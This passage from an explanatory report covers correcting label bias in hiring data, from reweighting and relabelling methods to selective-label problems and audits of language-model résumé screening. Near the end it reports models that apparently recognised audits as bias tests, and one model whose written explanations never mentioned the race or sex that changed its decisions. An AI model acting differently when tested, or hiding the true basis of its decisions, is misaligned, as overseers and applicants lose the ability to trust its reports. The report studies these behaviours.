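| Women admitted | 120 of 800 (15%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 190 |
| Men admitted | 50 of 200 (25%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 410 |
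| Rate treated as fair | 20% | 40% | |
| Women after correction | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Men after correction | 40 | 320 | 360 |

The fair rate for each programme is the average of the men's and women's rates. The explained part of the gap is the difference that would remain if everyone faced those rates:

$$D_{\text{explained}} = \sum_i \big[P(i \mid \text{man}) - P(i \mid \text{woman})\big]\,a_i = (0.2-0.8)\times 0.20 + (0.8-0.2)\times 0.40 = 0.12$$

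Here $i$ is a programme and $a_i$ is its fair rate. Choice of programme explains 12 percentage points of the original 22-point gap, which leaves 10 to correct. The developer relabels borderline applicants within each programme, 50 women and 50 men in all. Ordinary relabelling would have changed the labels of 110 women and 110 men and admitted 300 of each.

The fair rates are a guess, because averaging the two rates assumes that prejudice helped men about as much as it hurt women. The fair rate could instead be the share of all applicants whom each programme admitted, which was 17% in medicine and 43% in computer science. That would raise the explained part to 15.6 points and leave only 6.4 to correct. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this option because prejudice against medicine's many female applicants partly caused its low rate. Treating 17% as fair would penalise everyone who applied to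 medicine, most of them women.

Žliobaitė and colleagues say that data cannot determine which attributes are legitimate explanations for a gap between groups, and they leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field. In the census data, the attribute that explains most of the income gap between men and women is "relationship", which has values such as "husband" and "wife". It largely duplicates the sex attribute, so a developer who accepted it would find little left to correct. Working hours are a more plausible explanation, as the men worked an average of 42 hours a week and the women 36.

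The method also assumes that past discrimination did not affect the explanatory attribute. If the employer in the running example had rarely let women lead teams, counting management experience as legitimate would leave the resulting part of the gap uncorrected.

With several attributes, a developer must compare people who are alike in all of them. More attributes leave fewer people in each group, and if everyone is unique, no comparison is possible and no discrimination can be found. The researchers therefore sorted people into between five and 16 clusters of broadly similar individuals, though they admit they did not look for the best way to do this.

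In tests on the census data, correcting within groups reduced the unexplained gap to almost nothing for nearly every attribute the researchers tried. Accuracy on the original labels fell by at most five percentage points. Methods that equalised the overall rates overcorrected and disadvantaged men, most of all when the researchers treated marital status as a legitimate explanation for the gap.

### Working backwards from an assumed prejudice

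The methods described so far aim for a particular pattern of hiring rates. Another approach is to describe mathematically how prejudice turned true labels into recorded ones, then reverse the process.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, imagine recruiters who try to be accurate but have a bias against some group. They make two assumptions. The true labels satisfy some condition of fairness, for instance that men and women are equally likely to be qualified. And the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they can be, by a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, given the amount of bias in them. If the fairness condition is that the two groups are equally qualified, it follows that prejudice changes the odds of every woman by the same factor $k$:

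$$\frac{P(\text{recorded as hired})}{P(\text{recorded as rejected})} = k \times \frac{P(\text{qualified})}{P(\text{unqualified})}$$

Men's odds may change by a different factor. If the developer knew the factors, they could weight the records to cancel them. This would be equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of applicant would count slightly more than others. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predictions would approach the true probabilities.

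Nobody knows the factors, so the algorithm searches for them. It trains a model and checks how far women's selection rate is from the average. If the rate is too low, it gives more weight to the records of hired women and less to those of rejected women, then trains again. It repeats this until women's rate matches the average.

The search therefore assumes that men and women are equally qualified, and would "correct" history B just as it would the other two. The developer also has to specify whose labels are wrong. If the developer names only women as a protected group, the algorithm leaves the balance of men's records unchanged and raises women's rate to the men's 30%, which fits history A. If the developer names both sexes, the algorithm lowers men's odds and raises women's by the same factor. With no other features, both rates would end up at about 22%, close to history C.

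The correction also assumes that prejudice divided every woman's odds of being hired by the same number. Suppose history A is true, and the 1,000 women include 250 with strong applications, of whom 200 are qualified, and 750 with weaker ones, of whom 100 are qualified. The recruiters turned away half the qualified women in each group, so they hired 100 of the strong applicants and 50 of the weaker ones. This halved the women's probabilities of being hired, which does not divide all their odds by the same number. To bring the total back to 300, the algorithm has to multiply the odds by about three. It then predicts that 167 of the strong applicants and 133 of the weaker ones are qualified. The total is right, but the prediction is 33 too low for the strong applicants, who lost the most to prejudice, and 33 too high for the weaker ones.

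Jiang and Nachum compared their method with others on five datasets, including the census records. On the census records, their method cut the departure from equal selection rates from 0.117 to 0.004, while errors rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On data about crime in American communities, errors rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Errors were measured against the recorded labels, so they do not show whether the models' predictions moved closer to the truth.

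A test on images of handwritten digits does show this, because the researchers introduced the errors themselves. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2", then scored each method on correctly labelled images.

| Training method | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 97.9% |
| Wrong labels, no correction | 88.2% |
| Wrong labels, outputs adjusted after training | 89.8% |
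| Wrong labels, fairness penalty during training | 94.1% |
| Wrong labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 96.2% |

The weights removed most of the damage, but the researchers had given the algorithm the correct proportion of twos, one tenth. An employer would have to know what share of its female applicants were qualified, and that share differs between histories A, B and C. It is also much harder to recognize a mistaken rejection from a résumé than to see that a picture is not a two.

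### When a fairness rule recovers the best model

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that under some conditions a developer can find the best possible model without working out how many labels are wrong. The developer trains on the biased records as usual, but allows only models that, among people recorded as hired, select the same share of men as of women. Computer scientists call this rule equal opportunity.

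The theorem assumes that men's labels are right and that the best model would select equal shares of men and women and make mistakes at the same rate $\eta$ for both, spread evenly. Each qualified woman then has the same chance $\nu$ of being marked "rejected", whatever her other qualities. History A fits if the recruiters turned women away at random.

Suppose $\eta$ is 10%. The best model would select 250 men and 250 women. In each group, 225 of those selected would be qualified, and the model would miss another 75 qualified people. Since the recruiters rejected half of the qualified women, they hired only about 112 of the 250 women this model selects. Because that is less than half, a model that selects no women makes about 25 fewer errors on the hiring records, so ordinary training produces that model instead.

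Equal opportunity prevents this. A model that selects no women recorded as hired cannot select any men recorded as hired either. Rejecting the 250 men would add 200 errors, far more than the 25 saved, so training produces the best model. The rule works with the biased labels because the recruiters turned women away at random, so the women they hired are a fair sample of the qualified ones, though there are too few of them.

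More generally, if women are a share $s$ of the applicants, the method works when

$$(1-s)(1-2\eta) + s\,\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big] > 0$$

In the example, this condition holds as long as the recruiters rejected fewer than about 89% of qualified women. It is harder to satisfy if women are a larger share of the applicants or if the features are less informative. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

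The guarantee does not hold in the other histories. In history C, 75 of the 300 men recorded as hired were unqualified. A model that made no mistakes would select all 150 women recorded as hired but only 225 of the 300 men, or 75%. The rule would forbid that model, leaving the developer with one that wrongly rejected some women or wrongly selected some men. In history B, a perfect model would satisfy the rule, since it would select everyone recorded as hired. With imperfect features, the rule might exclude the best model, but it would probably do less harm than requiring equal selection rates. The rule would compare the wrong people if prejudice fell more heavily on some kinds of qualified women, because the women hired would no longer be a fair sample of those qualified.

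Blum and Stangl also looked at weights. If men's labels are right and men and women are equally qualified, the correct weight for hired women in the running example, relative to rejected women, is

$$\frac{0.30/0.70}{0.15/0.85} \approx 2.43$$

Kamiran and Calders make the same relative correction, but partly by marking men down. The weights are enough if the only problem is that recruiters mislabelled qualified women at random, but they can fail if some women are also missing from the records.

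Suppose 250 of 1,000 women are qualified, but two-thirds of the unqualified ones never apply. The employer receives 500 applications from women and, out of prejudice, hires only 125 of the 250 qualified applicants, which is 25% of the women who applied. If it also hires 25% of the men who applied, the impact ratio is 1.0 and every weight is 1, so reweighing changes nothing, even though half of the qualified women have the wrong label. According to the theorem, requiring equal opportunity can still produce the best model here. Requiring equal selection rates can fail, because the best model would select half of the women who applied.

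*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of applicants and any family of models, provided that the best model in the family is robust, but the developer still has to assume that this model is fair.

### Using men's records alone, or supplying the error rates

Blum and Stangl remark that if the same model were best for both groups, a developer could learn it from the advantaged group alone. In the running example, the developer would discard the women's records, train on the men's and apply the resulting model to everyone. Ceccon and colleagues tested a version of this by changing a fifth of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels, then comparing models trained on both groups with models trained only on the advantaged group.

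In six of eight comparisons, leaving out the mislabelled group slightly narrowed the gap in how often the models identified deserving members of each group, but most of the differences were well within the margin of error. The gap narrowed most clearly in census data comparing married and unmarried people, from about 43 to 29 percentage points. So a modest amount of label bias can make a group's records useless or even harmful to that group. But training on men alone would not help in history C, where some of the men's labels are wrong. A model trained only on men would also miss qualifications that are more common among women, such as a degree from a women's college.

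A developer who has some idea of the error rates can build them into training. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, the model predicts the true label, and a short program converts that into a prediction of the recorded label. Suppose the model gives a woman a 60% chance of being qualified, and the program encodes a rule that recruiters reject half of qualified women and all unqualified ones. The predicted chance that the records show her as hired is then 30%. Training compares this prediction with the records and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. After training, the developer uses the model without the program.

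For label bias, the program needs at most four numbers: the rates at which recruiters reject qualified men, reject qualified women, hire unqualified men and hire unqualified women. Setting these rates to match history A, B or C would produce three different models from the same records. In experiments on artificial data with known bias, the program was fairer and more accurate on the true labels than methods that assume one fixed kind of bias, including relabelling. It also worked on real tabular and image data when the researchers gave it estimates of the bias.

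Those estimates can come from a small set of records that have both a biased and an unbiased label, such as rejected applications that outside assessors have reread. If the assessors judged that 18 of 100 rejected women were qualified, the developer would estimate that the recruiters turned away half of all the qualified women. But with a sample of 100, the true share turned away could easily be anywhere from about 37% to 59%, even if the assessors made no mistakes.

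## Training on later performance instead of past decisions

The corrections described so far all try to undo the prejudice in the recruiters' decisions. A developer could instead ignore those decisions and train a model on what happened afterwards, such as how well people did the job, how long they stayed, or what grades they earned.

A model that predicts performance is not directly trained to copy a recruiter who rejected good female candidates. It may even correct for prejudice in the features. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which teachers are biased against Black students, who may then earn better college grades than their recommendation letters suggest. A model trained on college grades could learn to adjust for this, but only if it has data on race, and the law may not allow that.

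### Selective labels

The employer in the running example knows how 450 of its 2,000 applicants performed, but not how the other 1,550 would have performed. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for the people whom earlier decision-makers selected.

The recruiters chose the 450 because they seemed good, so the missing outcomes matter more than they would if the 450 were a random sample. Suppose the recruiters usually rejected applicants without experience but hired a few who were outstanding at interview. Most of those few do well, so a model trained on the performance of everyone hired may give experience little weight. An employer who used the model to hire inexperienced people without interviewing them would probably find that fewer of them did well. And if the recruiters never hired anyone from a certain college, the data contain no outcomes for its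 graduates.

### How selection can reverse a prejudice

Prejudice also affects who ends up in the performance data. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have identical recorded features, and an interview reveals how well each would do in the job on a scale from 0 to 100. Both sexes are spread evenly along the scale. The recruiters hire men who score above 50 but, out of prejudice, only women who score above 70. They keep no record of the scores.

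The 50 men hired will average 75 in the job, and the 30 women 85. A model trained on these results, with sex as a feature, will predict 85 for women and 75 for men with the same records. The true average for all applicants, hired or not, is 50 for both sexes. The model overestimates both groups, but women by more, so it would favour them over equally good men.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this "bias reversal" and prove a general version. For applicants with recorded features $x$,

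$$E[Y \mid x, \text{hired}] = E[Y \mid x] + E[U \mid x, \text{hired}]$$

where $Y$ is performance and $U$ is how much better or worse the recruiters expect an applicant to do than others with the same record. In the example, the last term is 25 for men and 35 for women. Raising the bar for women can only increase it or leave it unchanged, so the more prejudiced the recruiters are, the more the model favours women. The result still holds if recruiters make random mistakes, under a mild condition on how those mistakes are distributed.

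The same reasoning applies if a college sets a lower admission standard for a group. The students it admits from that group will do worse on average, and a model trained on their grades may give lower scores to later applicants from the group.

The reversal can happen only if recruiters know something useful that is not in the data. If they had judged the 200 applicants only on the recorded features, the women they hired would have been no better than other women with the same records, and the last term would be zero.

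It also requires the developer to train only on people whose performance is known. Some developers code rejected applicants as failures to use all the records. In the example, the men's average would then be 37.5 (half at 75 and half at zero) and the women's 25.5, so the model would favour men again. Training on the hiring decisions themselves has the same effect.

The effect of leaving out sex is harder to predict. In the example, the model would score everybody at about 79. More generally, the effect depends on which women the higher bar keeps out. If it mostly excludes women whose applications resemble men's, the few who get past it will be very good, and they will raise the model's scores for everyone with similar applications, most of whom are men.

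Rambachan and Roth checked the theory on records of searches from the New York police's programme of stopping and questioning people in the street. Prejudice adds people to this data instead of keeping them out. They simulated different levels of prejudice by treating some real searches as if they had never happened. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians grew, a model trained on whether searches had found contraband put fewer Black pedestrians in the half it rated riskier, while a model trained to predict whom the police would search put more of them there.

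### Fairness adjustments on selected data

A developer worried about bias may adjust a performance model until it passes a fairness test. Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that this adjustment can leave the model unfair, or make it unfair, if the test includes only people whom prejudiced decision-makers selected.

Suppose half of the 1,000 men and half of the 1,000 women in the running example have strong applications. Among both men and women, 60% of those with strong applications would do well in the job, compared with 40% of the others. The recruiters hired 200 men with strong applications and 100 with weaker ones, but all 150 women they hired had strong applications. They chose at random among applicants of the same sex and application strength.

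A model that passes only strong applications would treat the sexes equally, passing 60% of the good men and 60% of the good women who applied. But the developer can test it only on the people the employer hired. Among those who did well in the job, the model passes 120 of the 160 men, or 75%, and all 90 women, so it looks biased against men. Applying the equal-opportunity rule to this group would make the developer turn away a quarter of the women with strong applications.

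| Share of good performers whom the model passes | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Among people hired, before adjustment | 75% | 100% |
| Among people hired, after adjustment | 75% | 75% |
| Among all applicants, before adjustment | 60% | 60% |
| Among all applicants, after adjustment | 60% | 45% |

The adjustment disadvantages the same group as the original prejudice did. This is consistent with bias reversal. In both cases, women faced a higher bar, so those who were hired are unusually strong. Rambachan and Roth consider a model that treats the hired women as typical and so overrates other women, whereas Kallus and Zhou consider a developer who sees the hired women passing easily and holds all women to a stricter standard.

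Kallus and Zhou also used the New York police data. They trained a model to predict which people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one, then adjusted it to wrongly flag 11% of the innocent people stopped in each racial group. They estimated that, across the city's whole population, the model would wrongly flag 11% of innocent non-Hispanic white people, 14% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

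They propose weighting each record so that the selected people resemble the full population. In the example, the employer hired 200 of the 500 men with strong applications, so each would count as 2.5 men, and each of the 100 men it hired with weaker applications would count as five. An employer can calculate these weights because it has the applications of the people it rejected. But the method assumes that selection depended only on recorded features, so it fails if recruiters relied on what they saw at interview. It also cannot help with the women in this example, because the recruiters hired none with weaker applications, so there are no such records to weight.

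### Is the performance measure fair?

The examples so far have assumed that the employer measures performance correctly. Isley and colleagues note that success in a job is ambiguous. Many employers rely on supervisors' ratings. Courts also examine these ratings when an employer uses them to defend a test. If supervisors are prejudiced, their ratings reintroduce label bias. In the example of the 200 identical applicants, the hired women outperformed the hired men by ten points. If supervisors marked every woman down by 15 points, the women's average would fall to 70, five points below the men's, and the model would learn to prefer men.

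Bias reversal therefore offers little protection unless the ratings are fair, which they may not always be. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites research finding that managers wrongly judged women to have less potential, and warns that performance evaluations in general may be biased. Ratings can also be uninformative. At the company in that study, mid-year ratings had three levels, and only 13% of workers received the top one.

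Discrimination can also affect measures that seem more objective, such as sales figures or how long someone stays. A manager who gives women the worst sales territories will lower their sales. If women leave because a manager harasses them, a model trained on retention will learn to give lower scores to applicants who resemble them. Its predictions may be accurate, since the next woman might well leave for the same reason, but she would be rejected because of the employer's own behaviour.

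Grades can also reflect disadvantage, even if professors mark every exam fairly. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a college where admitting more minority students would lower average first-year grades because those students had gone to worse schools. Students with less money may also have to work during term or do without a tutor. A college that trains a model on first-year grades will favour applicants who had more support, even if the others would have caught up by graduation.

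### Interviewing applicants the model is unsure about

An employer can get some of the missing outcomes by selecting some applicants it would normally reject. Choosing them at random would be wasteful, so Li and colleagues tested a method that favours applicants for whom the model's predictions are most uncertain.

The researchers used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company, from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants from the application alone, and about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire. The researchers compared the recruiters with two models. Both models started with the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and learned to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed.

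The first model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted chance of being hired} + 1.96 \times \text{uncertainty}$$

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose features are unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 30% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 25% with an uncertainty of 8 points. The first model ranks the first applicant higher. The second model scores them at about 34% and 41%, so the employer interviews the second applicant and uses the result to improve the model's later predictions, a strategy computer scientists call exploration.

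| | Recruiters | Model without exploration | Model with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share of interviews leading to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models seem to have been much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but the model without exploration more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. When the researchers removed information on applicants' race and sex from the exploring model, its Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still higher than the recruiters' share.

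This was a simulation on old records, so the models did not decide who was interviewed. If the exploring model picked 50 theatre majors and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five. The researchers estimated the hiring rates in the last row by giving extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the ones the models picked, much as Kallus and Zhou propose. This method assumes that the recruiters had no useful information beyond the recorded features.

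Li and colleagues could test that assumption because the company assigned applications to recruiters at random. If recruiters were good at spotting talent that the data missed, applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better at interview than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did not. This supports the estimates, but it also suggests that Rambachan and Roth's reversal would have had little effect at this stage of the company's hiring.

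The models predicted another human decision, not performance, so they could still have learned any prejudice of the interviewers, though they may have avoided that of the recruiters who read applications. The researchers would have needed performance data to check this, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had job ratings.

### Cowgill's field experiment

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment in which applicants chosen by a model actually got interviews. A large company trained the model on several hundred thousand old applications for software engineering jobs. It labelled an application a success if the applicant had received an offer and a failure otherwise, even if the applicant had never been interviewed.

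The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. A random half of these were guaranteed an interview, and recruiters decided whether to interview the other half as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the flagged applicants anyway, and the guarantee added about another 30%. Of these extra applicants, whom recruiters would have rejected, 37% passed their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass than people whom both the model and the recruiters favoured, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Those hired were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive on measures such as the amount of code they wrote. The model helped women, racial minorities, and people without referrals or degrees from elite colleges.

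This is surprising, because Rambachan and Roth show that labelling everyone without an offer a failure passes prejudice on. Cowgill's explanation is that the recruiters were inconsistent, which created an accidental experiment. Suppose they repeatedly choose between a man and a woman for one interview. The woman would pass 60% of the time and the man 30%, but prejudiced recruiters choose the woman only 40% of the time. The records count as successes 24% of the women (0.4 × 0.6) and 18% of the men (0.6 × 0.3), so a model trained on them will choose the woman every time.

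If they had chosen the woman only 20% of the time, the figures would have been 12% and 24%. The model would then always choose the man, which is worse for women than the recruiters were. In general, if recruiters choose the woman with probability $q$, the model will favour her only if

$$\frac{p_w}{p_m} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

where $p_w$ and $p_m$ are the chances that the woman and the man would pass. If they are equally good, the left side is 1, and any prejudice at all makes the model choose the man. So this mechanism can help when prejudiced recruiters overlook much better candidates, but it would not help the equally qualified women in history A.

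Prejudiced interviewers limit it further. If they failed half of the women who deserved to pass, the woman in the example would pass only 30% of the time, the same as the man. Cowgill shows that once the grading of outcomes is biased enough, no amount of inconsistency in choosing whom to interview can help.

The experiment provided evidence about people whom recruiters would have rejected, but only those the model selected. It could not show how many of the other roughly 39,000 applicants would have passed.

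### Costs, delays and small numbers

Interviewing people the model is unsure about takes up employees' time. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the exploring model's estimated hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the other model's, which would mean about 114 fewer hires over the test period's 2,275 interviews. The estimates are noisy, though, and the two models performed about equally well by the end. Exploration should also take up fewer interviews as the model learns, because the bonuses shrink. If the candidates selected through exploration turn out to be weaker, the increase in diversity may shrink too.

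Learning about job performance is much more expensive, because the employer has to hire people. Suppose the employer in the running example hired 20 of the 850 women it had rejected, chosen at random. In history A, three or four of them would probably be qualified, with only about a 2% chance that none were. In history B, none would be qualified. The employer could therefore tell the two histories apart fairly well, but even in history A it would have hired about 16 unqualified people. It would also have learned very little about which kinds of women its recruiters had misjudged.

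Following rejected applicants' careers elsewhere would be cheaper. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University, tracked job applicants' later employment and found that an AI assessment tool predicted it substantially better than recruiters did. But later employment also depends on other employers, who may share the first employer's prejudices.

Performance also takes time to observe. An interview result may be available within weeks, but a useful performance rating might take a year, and a promotion longer. In Li and colleagues' data, only 8% of the people hired were promoted during the study period. By the time an employer has enough outcomes to train a model, the job may have changed.

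A Fortune 500 company could not build a reliable model of job performance from its 296 rated workers, so a firm that hires ten people a year has little chance of doing so. Universities have more applicants but often wait longer for results. The Texas programme that used GRADE admitted only about 92 of its 588 applicants in 2013. A doctorate often takes five years or more, so a model trained in 2013 to predict completion would have had to rely mostly on students admitted in 2008 or earlier.

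## Screening with general-purpose language models

An employer with too few records to train its own model can paste a résumé and a job description into a general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model's developer first trains it to predict the next word in vast collections of text, then adjusts it using feedback from people or other software on which answers are better.

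Neither the training on text nor the training on feedback uses the employer's hiring records, so the training data has no hiring decisions from the employer to relabel or reweigh. The model can still learn prejudice from the text, and the feedback may reduce it, leave it unchanged or bias the model in the opposite direction. The employer usually cannot inspect or change the text or the feedback. It controls only the instructions it gives the model, what it leaves in the résumé and how it uses the model's answer.

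An employer that fine-tunes a language model, training it further on the employer's own past decisions, again risks teaching it past discrimination. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, using 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles. Each profile had one score calculated from the applicant's competencies and another that included a gender bias. Scoring systems built on two older language models learned the bias when trained on the biased scores. Removing information about gender from the text or from the model's internal calculations prevented this. Unlike the researchers, however, an employer that fine-tunes a model on its own records does not know which of them are biased.

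### Name-swap audits, 2024 to 2026

Correspondence experiments are much easier to run on software than on recruiters. In a name-swap test, researchers give a model the same résumé under different names and compare the answers.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) was an influential early test. Wilson and Caliskan put names typical of Black and white men and women on 554 résumés, and used three models to convert the résumés and 571 job descriptions into embeddings. For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the description. White names were significantly overrepresented in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%. Male names were significantly overrepresented in 52% and female names in 11%.

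However, the white names in that test were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the names of Black men, roughly matching the two groups' shares of the population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names were favored in 52% of tests and white names in 22%. The 85% figure may therefore reflect how often a name appeared in the models' training data as much as race.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked chat models for yes-or-no decisions on whether to interview applicants. With short prompts that warned against bias, interview rates were nearly equal across race and gender. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by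 up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of itself was causing the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.1% of the total. No later model significantly favoured white names, and most favoured Black ones. The table shows five of the models.

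| Model | White minus Black callback rate (points) | Male minus female callback rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The largest gaps were 3.0 points in favour of Black applicants, from a small Llama model, and 5.8 points in favour of women, from Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues think developers' later training against bias explains the reversal. That seems plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and only one of them dates from before 2024.

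Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no difference between groups when they tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests, using 12 base profiles in each of three fields (hiring, lending and medical triage) under 40 names, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a clear gap once they corrected for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and probably no more than 0.5.

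Two months later, an audit of older and smaller models found a gap in favour of men. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0 to 2.8% on average. But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", where the female ones had words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers separated the effect of such wording from that of explicit gender markers (name, title and pronouns). Where the markers had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

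### Why the audits disagree

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of model, even among models from the same company. A larger Llama model showed no clear racial gap, unlike the small one with the 3-point gap.

Another reason is how researchers signal race and sex. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of equally qualified applicants and let the models decline to choose. The models declined less often when an award or professional association explicitly stated the applicant's group than when only the name suggested it. With these explicit signals, they chose a white man over an equally qualified rival 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

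The models' choices also vary by job. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between applicants, most favoured women and Black applicants for several jobs, but the gaps shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German. GPT-5 chose almost evenly throughout.

Researchers also give models different tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to call back, while a DeepSeek model estimated higher salaries for men in Keita and colleagues' test. The résumés were also worded differently, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a model could easily favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less.

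The order of applicants can have as much influence as their names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place. This was roughly twice the largest demographic difference, though the estimates were too imprecise to show that it was larger. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found instead that four models were more likely to pick the stronger of two résumés if it came second. Either effect could look like racial bias in an audit that always listed white applicants first.

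Models may also behave differently when they are obviously being tested. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested always ranked four copies of one application equally when only the names differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did the same for copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the researchers could not tell whether the models tied the applications because they had recognised a test or because the applications were otherwise identical. For their main ranking results, the researchers disguised the comparison by mixing applications of different quality.

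But their prompts were still very short, and they turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. The near-zero gaps therefore do not show how the same models would behave if the prompts included the company descriptions that Karvonen and Marks used.

### Removing names and adding instructions

Removing names is easy, but it leaves the proxies in the rest of the résumé. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

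Telling a model to ignore race and sex worked only in the simplest tests. Karvonen and Marks tried four warnings, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed account of fair hiring, and none reliably prevented the gaps that realistic details produced. Asking for an explanation before the decision removed the racial gap in three leading models, but the gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10%.

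Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its written explanations never mentioned race or sex. An employer that checks for discrimination by reading a model's explanations could miss every such case.

Keita and colleagues tried a different instruction, telling five models to play a senior personnel expert with fairness training. All five still estimated higher salaries for men. The gap was larger in some models and smaller in others than when they played an ordinary recruiter.

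### Editing the model's internal representations

As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for passages about white people and for otherwise similar passages about Black people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, $u$, that is associated with race. They then changed each list $v$ as follows:

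$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of the list along that direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 4 and 2, a résumé at 3.7 moves to the midpoint, 3, and the rest of its representation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and sex at every layer of the model.

In four open models, the edit reduced gaps of up to 11 points to below 2.5, and usually to below 1. Although the directions came from passages that stated or hinted at race directly, the edit also reduced the gap between graduates of different colleges. This suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college, not just responding to its prestige.

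Changing the models' internal calculations lowered their scores on a broad test of knowledge modestly, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points depending on the model. The larger obstacle is access. An employer can make this change to an open model on its own computers, but generally not to a commercial model that it uses over the internet.

### Fixed scoring criteria

An employer can also ask a model narrower questions, such as whether a résumé shows that the applicant has managed a budget, and combine the answers by a fixed rule. *Can AI Judge You?* compared this kind of rubric with overall scores and yes-or-no decisions. The yes-or-no decisions were of little use because the models shortlisted every version of the résumés in that test. The overall scores responded more to changes in qualifications, but the same score meant different things from different models.

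Those results are about recognising qualifications, so they do not show that a rubric narrows gaps between groups. The best evidence that it does is Isley and colleagues' admissions experiment, where the language model filled in the rubric but did not rate anyone. A general-purpose model that both fills in the rubric and judges how impressive each answer is would have more opportunities to introduce bias.

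### Models that look fair because they judge badly

A model that gave every applicant 92 out of 100 would pass any name-swap test. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, found something close to this in an audit of 13 versions of eight chatbots. The audit used three fictitious résumés, for jobs in finance, personnel and fraud prevention, under 18 names and with no name. The fast version of Grok looked like one of the fairest because its average scores for the finance and personnel résumés were the same for every group.

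Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs.

| Résumé submitted for the personnel job | Grok (fast) | ChatGPT (fast) |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel manager | 92 | 83 |
| Fraud-team manager | 92 | 61 |
| Finance manager | 89 | 24 |

Grok gave applicants nearly the same scores whether or not they had relevant experience, so equal scores across groups were not evidence that it judged applicants fairly. An employer using these scores would need some other way to choose among applicants, which might itself have a disparate impact.

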